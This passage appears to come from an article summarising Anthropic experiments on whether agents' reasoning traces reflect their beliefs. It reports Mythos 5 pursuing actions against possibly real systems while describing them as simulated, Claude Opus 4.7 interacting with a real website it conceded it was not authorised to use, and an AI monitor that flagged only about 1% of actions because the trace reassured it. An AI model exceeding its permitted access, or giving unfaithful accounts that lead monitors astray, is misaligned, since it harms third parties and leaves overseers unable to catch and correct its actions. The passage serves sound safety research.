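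The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of answers acknowledged that they might, but by action 250 of nearly 1,900 this had fallen to about 15%. In another test, describing the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read raised the share of answers acknowledging possible real effects from 13% to 27%. A quiz about the agent's own conduct is less trustworthy than one about rooms and keys because the answers can depend on who will read them.

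To test whether the stated belief affected the action, researchers edited the latest tool result at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. They added signs that the system was real and let the model continue. The share of traces in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from pursuing the original route. This is good evidence that the model didn't need to be sure it was in a simulation to act, although it may have written "might be real" while still treating that as unlikely.

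A second model, which Anthropic used internally for research, behaved differently. In the original run, it stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Researchers replayed that moment many times, inserting different sentences at the start of the model's reasoning, and counted how often it stopped within ten steps.

| Inserted sentence | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
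| Neutral | 14% |
| The company is real | 100% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |

This shows that an open-ended agent relied causally on its trace, with a neutral control and effects in the predicted directions. It doesn't show that the research model relied on its trace more than Mythos 5 did, because the researchers edited the trace in one experiment and the tool results in the other. The inserted declaration was also much blunter than the hints Mythos 5 received.

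Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its trace, it correctly described the target as a real website but treated the site as part of the exercise. When asked, the model claimed to be authorised in 75% of answers, but when asked who had given permission, it conceded in every case that it wasn't authorised. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, while evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The original prompt didn't state which systems were off limits, so the log contained no explicit rule to compare with the model's belief about permission.

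Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, so these were not cases of misleading reports. The logs prove that Mythos 5's statements that its environment was simulated were false, but it is still unclear whether the model believed them. A tool that translates internal activity into text produced signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where the trace described the environment as simulated. However, the tool can produce false content, and Anthropic regards this evidence as only weakly suggestive. Either the model believed in the simulation, a false belief reached through biased reasoning, or it didn't and the trace was unfaithful.

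A supervisor can miss problems with or without the trace. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of actions because the trace led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Given only the tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor flagged the internal research model's run only because the model had written in its trace about the harm it noticed. The monitor found nothing to flag in that run's tool calls and results.
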